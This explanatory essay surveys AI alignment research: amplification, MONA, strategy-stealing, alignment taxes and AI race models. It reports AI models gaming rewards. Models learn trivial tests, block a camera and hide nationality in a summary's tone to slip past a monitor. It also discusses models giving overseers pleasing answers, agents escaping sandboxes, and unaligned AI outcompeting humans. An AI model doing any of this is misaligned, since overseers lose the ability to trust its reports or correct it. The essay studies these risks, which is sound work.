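Hubinger's *amplification alongside RL* trains a separate agent on the reward instead of X. The agent learns in the simulator with few restrictions, apart from a penalty when the amplified system judges that the agent might do something catastrophic. X copies the amplified system and also learns to give H the information needed to predict what the agent will do and how the simulator will respond. The developer then discards the agent and uses only X. If the agent has discovered that every third bus should skip the busiest stop, X has to tell H enough about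 bunching for H to predict this. Christiano's proposal to train an agent and a question-answerer together is similar but doesn't discard the agent.

In this design, X is never rewarded for results, so its training stays short-sighted. The danger is that the agent might act to influence what X learns, or break out of its sandbox, before the developer discards it. Hubinger thought the design could be significantly more competitive in training than other forms of amplification, because the agent learns with almost no constraints, or significantly less competitive, because the developer must train two models and one may be hard to predict. The design's performance should again approach that of HCH. Anything the agent knows that X can't explain to H is lost when the developer discards the agent.

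### MONA

Google DeepMind has tested a different mixture, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score at the end strengthens the earlier steps that made it possible, including any step that rigged the score. Ordinary training optimises step 1 for r₁ + r₂ + … up to the end of the task, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for each step. MONA optimises it for r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the step led to.

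In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in three test environments. They gave both methods the same rewards in the two environments that used language models.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then a program, and earned reward for each test the program passed. A second model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The researchers told the first model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems to learn much from training.

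The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, a model that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

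Camera Dropbox is a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the box go in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | Higher reward, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests | Lower reward, but better programs |
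| Loan decisions | Above 0.4, by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary | About 0.4, without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |

All the performance that MONA gave up in these tests was worthless or unwanted. In the loan task, it gave up as much as 0.6 of average reward, which a model could earn only by discriminating. The losses were harmless because of how the researchers designed the tasks. Real tasks will also contain good strategies that look wrong to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder, and thought MONA would struggle to find such a move, if it could find one at all. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct cheating.

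They also proved that MONA can do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval for a step equals how well an expert would do from that point on. The expert's next step is always among the options, so if the model always picks the step with the highest total, it does at least as well as the expert. With ideal approval, it finds the best possible strategy. The proofs assume perfect training, and a human overseer's estimates will be far from ideal.

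MONA requires more judgement than training on results, since a task with fifty steps needs fifty approvals instead of one check at the end. An amplified overseer could supply these approvals, but would need extra computation at every step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with approval from a learned model instead of perfect approval. In the original study's neural-network version of the game, ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and warned that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath thought the low figure reflected too little training, so the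 run doesn't show how safe or capable an agent with learned approval would be after full training. Farquhar and colleagues had found that even rather inaccurate approval could work well in the grid game, as long as the agent planned a suitable number of steps ahead.

### One coding job under three rewards

Suppose the town wants a program that sorts bus departures by time, and a coding agent writes the tests first and the program second.

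If the agent is rewarded for the share of its own tests that pass, its easiest plan is to write ten copies of a test in which the departures are already in order, and then a program that returns the list unchanged. In the Google DeepMind experiment, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this trick after about 500 training steps, on a problem that asked for a sorted list of numbers.

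If the reward depends only on an overseer's approval, the overseer reads the tests and the program with help from copies of X, without running either. The copies help the overseer see that no test contains an unsorted list, so a program that returns its input unchanged earns little. But the overseer may miss the error in a program that sorts times as text, which puts 10:05 before 9:50.

In a mixture like MONA, the overseer's approval alone decides the reward for the tests, so the agent gains nothing later by making them easy. The program then earns the share of tests it passes, plus some weight times the overseer's approval. The scores below are invented:

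| Program | Results alone | Approval alone | Results + 0.1 × approval | Results + 0.5 × approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program that mishandles times after midnight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Better program that the overseer can't follow | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Program that just stores the ten expected answers | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same cheat, well hidden | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

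With a weight of 0.1, the better program beats the ordinary program and the obvious cheat, but ties with the hidden cheat. At any weight above 0.2, the ordinary program beats both the better program and the hidden cheat, and it puts the town's night buses in the wrong order. No weight selects the better program and rejects the hidden cheat, because the overseer can't tell them apart, and only a better overseer can. MONA doesn't help, since storing the answers takes a single step.

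Even when a cheat and an honest answer earn the same reward, training may favor one, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which it favors the cheat. Adding approval to the reward also gives the agent something new to exploit, for example by writing comments that reassure the overseer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes this point about every component a developer adds to a reward.

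### How much outcome reward to let in

Experiments support the claim that more outcome reward brings back cheating. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent planned for reward. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well when the approval was noisy. A range of intermediate horizons usually avoided both failure and cheating, but in a real task nobody would know in advance where that range ends.

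Outcomes can also influence training through the approval itself. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. At the safe end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task. A less restrictive method is to approve steps whose value the overseer can see, even if the AI must carry out the rest, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

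There is less evidence that outcome reward recovers performance. Most of it comes from tasks with reliable checks, such as the competition mathematics on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In Google DeepMind's coding test, letting the results influence the tests made the programs worse. Outcome reward restores real ability only to the extent that the result is hard to fake, and developers use amplification mainly for tasks where it is easy to fake. Even with an accurate reward, planning further ahead doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

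Keeping results out of the reward doesn't end the cheating either. In the rubric experiments, models learned to exploit a judge that had no access to results.

Farquhar and colleagues left mapping the trade-off in a realistic setting to future work, and Heath's runs were too short to map it even for the grid game. A developer who wanted to add a fifth as much outcome reward to an amplified system today would have no measurement of the gains or risks.

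## The strategy-stealing assumption and the demand for competitive alignment

Developers consider adding outcome rewards to amplification because they want a safe system to be almost as capable as an unsafe one. If a town could accept a planner that cost three times as much or made somewhat worse plans, nobody would need to risk the cheating that outcome rewards bring back. Early on, Christiano argued that safe systems must be competitive because people would otherwise feel pressure to abandon them. He later added an argument about what happens to people who use safe systems while somebody else uses an unsafe one.

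In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He hopes that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like. This would follow if humans could copy whatever the AI does. For example, if the AI gets rich by trading shares, people with an equally capable aligned AI can trade the same way and keep the profits.

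The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money, land and computers are flexible in this sense, unlike a universe full of paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal.

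Under the strategy-stealing assumption, an aligned AI has to gather resources as effectively as its rivals do and leave people in control of them, but it doesn't have to know what a good future looks like. Christiano described this as a lower standard, and it is an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable. But the assumption makes competitiveness essential, because people whose AI is much weaker than a rival's can't copy the rival's strategy.

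### Ninety-nine groups against one

The 99% comes from a theorem by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total, so one player's gain is a loss to the others. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends only on what everybody does and not on who the player is. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

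Suppose there are 100 players, and the AI is one of them.

1. The humans learn the AI's strategy, including the odds with which it picks each action.
2. They divide into 99 groups of the AI's size, here one player each, and every group follows that strategy independently.
3. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 players expect the same share, which is 1/100, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.
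4. The humans together expect 99/100.

The humans don't need to understand the world better than the AI, and the 99 groups don't need to coordinate with one another. Taylor pointed out that not needing to coordinate helps if the AI can spy on a large human coalition more easily than humans can spy on the AI.

The guarantee is weaker when the unaligned side is large. A coalition of 65 players facing 35 opponents can form only one full group of 35, and one commenter noted that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can't get more than half the total.

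Taylor also saw a problem with step 1. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on location. If the AI buys the land next to a bus depot, 99 groups can't buy the same land. They would have to copy the way the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could do that. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* adds that humans may understand a strategy and still be unable to carry it out. An investment firm that learns its competitor is training a model on market data gains little if it has no engineers, though it could copy the strategy if it had the competitor's code and data.

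### How copying can fail

Christiano wrote that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can act as if it were, and then study how it might fail. He listed eleven ways, and thought the most important was that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every smart AI wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but useless to everybody else. An alignment tax is a milder version of the same failure, since people can copy the strategy but need more resources to do so or get less from it.

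An operator who doesn't mind a catastrophe can use risky strategies that careful people won't copy, such as skipping the overseer to save the whole cost of amplification. Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

Human fragility is another disadvantage. People need food and air, and time to work out what they want, while an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague. Resources that people use to protect themselves can't go toward growth. Christiano noted that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, so the AI could have this disadvantage too.

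Unaligned AIs may also find it easier to work together. If their goals are easy to state exactly, several AIs can agree on an explicit compromise and pool their resources. Humans who are still unsure of their goals may not be able to form 99 equally efficient coalitions, but they could still draw lots for control of the pooled resources, divide what a coalition produces, or vote on how to use it. Christiano thought these methods would keep the problem small.

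Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to gaining this influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that a majority could perhaps tax away. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

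The other six failures are:

- changes in values from one generation to the next
- institutions that pursue agendas of their own
- people's vulnerability to manipulation
- ideas that are easier than others to persuade people of
- threats by a minority to destroy everything unless it gets an equal share
- strange effects that could arise if many civilisations like ours are simulations

Another researcher agreed with most of such a list but concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth anyone's time. That seems too harsh, because several items have a rough estimate of their size, and an approximation with known errors can still be useful. But cheaper training wouldn't remove most of these disadvantages, since even a perfectly aligned AI that cost nothing to train would still have fragile humans to protect.

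### Plans that nobody can check

In 2020 Christiano described a problem he calls inaccessible information, which could make an amplified system less competitive than its rival even if the system cost no more.

Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable questions would report it correctly without further training. He calls other facts inaccessible. A planner who predicts that 4,000 people will ride a new route on Monday can check by counting them. A model trained to predict tomorrow's passenger numbers might also predict next year's correctly, although Christiano didn't know whether this kind of transfer would work. The planner can't measure directly how content the passengers are and has to rely on their survey answers. A model trained to predict those answers may still contain a good deal of information about how content the passengers are,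 because that information helps it predict.

Training the model to answer questions about contentment as well, and checking that its answers are plausible and consistent, would not ensure that it reports what it knows. It could instead pass those checks by working out which answer will most please the person training it. This may require it to learn less, because it already predicts how people behave. A capable model can also keep false answers consistent.

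Strategy-stealing is harder when the information people care about is inaccessible. Suppose an AI finds a plan that leads to many paperclips. A counterpart of that plan might leave people in a good position, but they can follow it only if they can recognise it. If the number of paperclips is accessible and the real state of human affairs is not, an AI can plan for paperclips while people can't tell which plan to copy. The danger arises if even one long-term goal that benefits from gathering influence is accessible, whereas people need their own particular goal to be accessible.

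Christiano expected trouble even if people aimed for something nearer, such as being in a strong position next year. He imagined a company that made every decision by testing which option scored better on something easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and lose to competitors who took everything into account.

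Amplification helps only to the extent that subquestions can draw out what X has learned. If X has learned to sense when a town's residents are about to lose patience with their buses, but no chain of subquestions draws this out, the amplified system's judgments won't reflect it. A rival trained on results can act on the same sense without having to state it.

Christiano thought amplification or debate was unlikely to solve alignment on its own, mostly for reasons like these, although he still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. The argument is informal, and he saw two possible ways around it, though he didn't know how to make either work. Honest reporting might take less computation than working out the truth and then deciding what to say, and an earlier version of a model might help check a later one. A reviewer of the argument was more pessimistic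 and expected any method of unlocking inaccessible knowledge to bring a new weakness or a new loss of performance.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Dai raised a different objection in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, so that its users stay in control. But users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's real goals and pursues them with all its ability, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit the mistakes. People may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

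Suppose a town's bus service competes with a private operator run by an unaligned AI. The town's AI recommends buying a disused rail yard, because whoever owns it will control the best depot site in ten years. The mayor can't follow the reasoning and refuses. The town's AI defers to the mayor, so the operator buys the yard even though the two AIs are equally clever.

Christiano answered that the AI should serve broader wishes than the mayor's opinion of one purchase. By a user's short-term preferences he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which would cover the rail yard. Dai replied that Christiano had earlier used the phrase for much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the case for safety relied on the narrow meaning and the case for competitiveness on the broad one.

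According to Christiano, the narrow preferences apply to the distillation step. The AI that people end up using would learn from a smarter system, which would judge the value of a rail yard using everything an unaligned AI knows about it. In his view, the preferences that count are the ones the user would have after thinking it over. Another participant, Issa Rice, listed six senses in which preferences could be "short" or "long", and thought Christiano meant different ones on different points.

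This answer depends on amplification working very well. If the amplified system estimates the rail yard's value as accurately as the rival does, the mayor loses little by relying on it. If the system falls short, for example because the yard's value rests on inaccessible information, Dai's objection stands. Even under Christiano's answer, an AI that acts on what the mayor would want after reflection may have to buy the yard against the mayor's stated wishes, and the mayor may not feel in control.

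Dai also thought "assumption" was misleading, because Christiano was really proposing the goal of making strategy-stealing possible. That goal makes sense only if it is achievable and holding flexible influence would get people most of what they want. Otherwise it would be better to work on something else, such as coordination between governments. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

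### A game in which the best move is to surrender

Taylor's theorem applies only when the players divide a fixed total. Dai later constructed a small game to show what can happen when they don't. Two players, A and B, compete, and at most one can win:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender and let player B win. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

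To find A's best move, start with B's. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A's options are therefore worth:

- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for pressing
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for passing, since B will then press
- 2 for surrendering

A surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. A could have copied B's strategy of pressing the button, with the same 60% chance of winning, but A would rather B win than risk both losing. If A had valued B's victory at 0, as B values A's, A would have pressed the button. The player who cares less about a disaster has the advantage here, and a cheaper or more capable AI wouldn't change that.

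Dai invented the numbers, and people disagree about how often real competition resembles the game. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that if people had almost completely solved alignment, competition over the long-run future would be close to a fixed-total game, because the resources of space are roughly fixed. Dai disagreed, since the players can destroy resources in a war or waste them in a race. In one of Dai's examples, two players each own half of a galaxy and use part of it to compete for a second one. Each does best by using half of what it has, so they split the new galaxy evenly after using up a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources. Greenblatt guessed that fast spacecraft would take only a tiny fraction of the available resources, so the race would waste little. Neither had worked out the physics in detail.

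Another participant pointed out that only about two of the eleven ways Christiano lists that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail come from non-zero-sum games. The button game therefore strengthens the worries about recklessness and threats, but has little bearing on whether amplification can match unrestricted training.

### Goals that cost more to pursue

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Hubinger applies the idea of strategy-stealing to a single AI or training method. He calls a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces AI that is about equally good at pursuing all the goals people might give it.

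He measures this by comparing the AI with the best of many simple ways of acting, drawn at random, for a given goal. If the AI does about as well as the best of 1,000 draws, it has about 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If it matches the best of a million draws, it has about 20 bits. A method that reaches 20 bits for making money but only 10 for keeping the world in good shape fails his test.

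Hubinger's example is an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to do well. If the AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other goals, he may give it a lot of power to make money, or competition may force him to, and his other goals will suffer. This can happen even if no AI is unaligned.

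By this standard, an amplified system could beat a more capable rival if it were equally good at everything its users care about. Outcome-based training tends to produce uneven abilities. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. Amplification might produce more even abilities because the overseer can judge any kind of work, but inaccessible information would make them uneven too. Nobody has measured this unevenness for either method.

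Aligned AI may also lose because of what its users value. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this disadvantage from the alignment tax. An AI that refuses to lie because its users think lying is wrong may lose to one that lies, even if both cost the same to train.

His hardest case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants paperclips also wants resources left over to make them from, so the two sides can agree not to waste any. A locust has no reason to agree, because it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody who wants to use galaxies for something can copy that strategy. Whether locusts would win depends on how easy it is to defend a galaxy, which nobody knows. One commenter thought defence probably had the advantage and guessed that ignoring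 locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value.

### One-off losses and slower growth

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes losing some power once from gaining it more slowly than a rival. It gives the example of an investor who accidentally gives half a fund to a competitor. The investor still has the other half, but if the competitor then triples its money every year while the investor only doubles it, the investor's share of their combined money shrinks towards zero.

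The same distinction applies to the alignment tax. Suppose humans start with 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI with 1, and both grow continuously at steady rates. If the AI's yearly growth rate is higher by g, its resources equal the humans' after ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

| Human disadvantage | Human share after 10 years | Human share after 50 years | Time until the AI catches up |
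|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 10% | 98.9% | 98.9% | never |
| One-off loss of half | 98.0% | 98.0% | never |
| Growth 3 points slower a year | 98.7% | 95.7% | about 150 years |
| Growth 50 points slower a year | 40% | almost 0% | about 9 years |

Humans could afford to spend a great deal on a research project that makes amplification work, because they would pay for it only once. But a 10% overhead on every training run, or a model that earns 10% less every year, could slow their growth for as long as the competition lasts.

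Christiano's goal of 10% overhead looks comfortable in these terms if humans really start with 99% of resources. If the overhead makes human resources grow a tenth more slowly than the AI's, the gap is 3 points when the AI grows at 30% a year and 50 points when it grows at 500%. At either rate, the AI catches up only after multiplying its resources by 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹, far more than any economy on Earth could grow. If the overhead halves the human growth rate, the AI only has to multiply its resources by 99², or about 9,800.

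These figures assume that nobody attacks anybody and that the AI starts with 1%. If most of the AI in the world were unaligned, humans would have much less room for a tax that compounds.

Caring for people can itself be such a tax. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share for humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, so misaligned variants spread faster unless something holds them back. In the model, they take over if the share that aligned variants give away is larger than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources that monitors then remove.

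For example, suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources for humans. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 15% of their resources, the expected penalty is 7.5%, less than the 10% that aligned variants give up. Taking 30% would raise the penalty to 15%, which is enough to outweigh that advantage. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. If the penalty starts at 15%, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than a third of the population and take over when they make up more.

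The result depends on the assumption that variants spread in proportion to what they keep. In the model, a misaligned variant would incur a penalty if developers retired it or customers stopped using it.

### Stopping a rival without copying it

Humans can impose penalties as well as copy strategies. Christiano noted at the end of his 2019 post that a large coalition isn't limited to strategy-stealing, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

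Another of Taylor's theorems shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number share the prize. A coalition with more than half of the players can pick a number at random and have every member name it. Outsiders then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the coalition expects to win at least 99.9% of the prize, much more than its share of the players. This works only if the members act together and keep the number secret, which 99 groups copying the AI's strategy independently don't need to do.

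If humans can reliably find unaligned AIs and shut them down, their own AI doesn't need to match every strategy an unaligned AI could use, and they could accept a much larger alignment tax. But they would have to identify the unaligned systems, which is difficult if a misaligned model can pass its tests, and they would have to agree to act, which competing developers may not do.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep out locusts, but he finds the means frightening. These could include limits on reproduction, technology or military power, and whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or stop all progress.

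Humans would also have to act while they are still the majority. They would have about 150 years if their growth were 3 percentage points slower than the AI's, but about nine years if it were 50 points slower.

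## Whether developers in a race would pay the extra cost

A developer can use iterated amplification even if it costs more than unrestricted training, as long as it accepts losing some money, time or customers. Christiano doubted that many would. He argued that nobody can adopt an uncompetitive alignment method unilaterally. If keeping control of an AI makes it less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Governments could make everyone use the safer method, but he thought such rules were hard to enforce even within one country. A country that held back its AI industry would also risk being overtaken by a less careful one.

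A higher cost makes an agreement to pay it harder to reach, so Christiano wanted researchers to make the cost as low as possible. In a 2018 interview he said that how people behave probably affects the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but is much harder to change. Ten per cent more research would be very cheap, he said, while a similar change in behaviour would be a huge project.

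In the same interview he called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. A careful group with secure property could take its time, but most of the universe's resources have no owner, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them. But he added that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. A mayor, for example, would still want cheaper buses before the next election. He guessed that without competition the problem would be about a third as large.

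Jan Leike made a commercial version of the argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He argued that if several companies sell similar models and one model is worse at translation because of its safety training, customers who need translation will buy another. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch their software from one company's model to another's. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike noted that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

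Ten per cent is also the overhead Christiano hoped to achieve. But Leike was referring to a model that is worse or costs more to run, which customers notice at once. The extra training cost of iterated amplification is less visible, because X runs as fast as any other model of its size. The developer can spread that cost over every answer it sells, or accept a lower profit for a while.

### A race between teams that choose how careful to be

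Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
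- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't matter.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger the maximum μ, the more skill matters. When μ is small, almost any team can take the lead by cutting precautions, but when it is large, doing so rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

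Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself:

1. All n teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ.
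4. The team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n.
5. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(e × n). If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60% and each team has an 8% chance of building a successful AI. If all five chose complete safety, each would have a 20% chance. But if only one team did, its chance would be only about 3%, because it would almost always lose to a less careful rival, which illustrates Christiano's point about acting alone.

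Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

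More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in this model and, more surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At enmity e = 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead of the next one chooses a safety level of s = 0.2. Hubinger's test for training competitiveness assumes a team with a reasonable lead, and in this model the size of that lead limits the precautions the team takes.

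However, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

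The model can also show how much it would help to have a safety method that lowers a team's score less, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't use it for this. Suppose full precautions lower a team's score by k points instead of 1. The equilibrium becomes s = μ/(k × e × n). For five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, halving the penalty raises s from 0.4 to 0.8, and at k = 0.4 every team chooses complete safety. Teams can therefore choose complete safety even when it carries a penalty, but how small the penalty must be depends on the race. With ten teams, k would have to fall to 0.2.

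These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. In the model, the race has one winner and ends at once, nobody can inspect or punish a rival, and every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggested that teams might need some safety just to make their AI work in the real world. A later model, described in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, lets each team divide its spending between safety and performance, but spending more on safety still leaves less for performance.

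### How the tax changes as AI improves

In the race model, the cost of safety is fixed. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets it vary with how powerful the technology is. He defines the safety tax at each level of capability as the ratio of required spending on safety to spending on capability.

Spending on some problems levels off. Once engineers have error-correcting codes, they can send a clean signal over a noisy line at almost no extra cost. Spending on others, such as computer security, never stops because every advance opens new ways to attack. Many problems mix the two patterns, and iterated amplification probably would too. Developers would pay once to make it work and then keep paying for the extra calls in every training run.

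Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level, because the research needed to make a technology safe comes on top of the permanent cost of applying it. He lists four things that affect how hard it is to get everyone to pay, probably in this order of importance:

1. how high the peak is
2. how suddenly it arrives
3. how long it lasts
4. how high the tax stays in the long run

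He thinks people would have a relatively easy time if the tax never went above 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if it reached 1,000 times the spending on capability. A sudden peak is hard because, just after a big jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. Christiano's strict standard, that the extra cost should shrink towards zero as a share of the total, concerns only the last item on the list. A method could meet that standard and still be too expensive at the peak.

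In a companion essay, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) guesses that the tax will be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. He argues that systems about as good as people at research and planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base, to run a secret laboratory with enough computing power, or to steer an AI company that was watching for such attempts. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers will probably have worked out how to build systems that need little oversight.

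He also worries about this middle period because AI will probably do most of the research on both capability and safety by then, and may get better at one much sooner than the other. Progress on capability is easier to measure, so it may be easier to automate. Such a gap would be especially bad for iterated amplification, because if X improves quickly at anything a program can score but slowly at judging open-ended work, copies of X will give the overseer little help just when X is hardest to oversee.

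Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture and suspects that more advanced AI will have less need for simple measurements. One commenter gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would be good at philosophical questions by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. AI could also make the tax easier to bear if it helps companies and governments reach agreements before the peak arrives.

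If he is right, what developers have paid so far shows how they act when the extra cost is small. A company that accepts a small cost in 2026 might refuse a large one later, so refusing a small cost is more informative than accepting one.

### What developers have paid and refused

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano predicted that AI companies would put 5 to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about the risks to delay development by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad case. Alfour expected companies to put 1 to 5% into alignment, and said it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident.

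The best-known pledge came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Part of the plan was to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, which is the idea behind amplification. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

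The pledge was in the range Christiano had predicted, but the amount the team reportedly received was outside it. This case is the most relevant one for iterated amplification because OpenAI was being asked for computation to develop oversight methods with no immediate commercial use. The pledge was also for a fixed amount of computation, so it would have become a smaller share of the total every year as OpenAI bought more chips.

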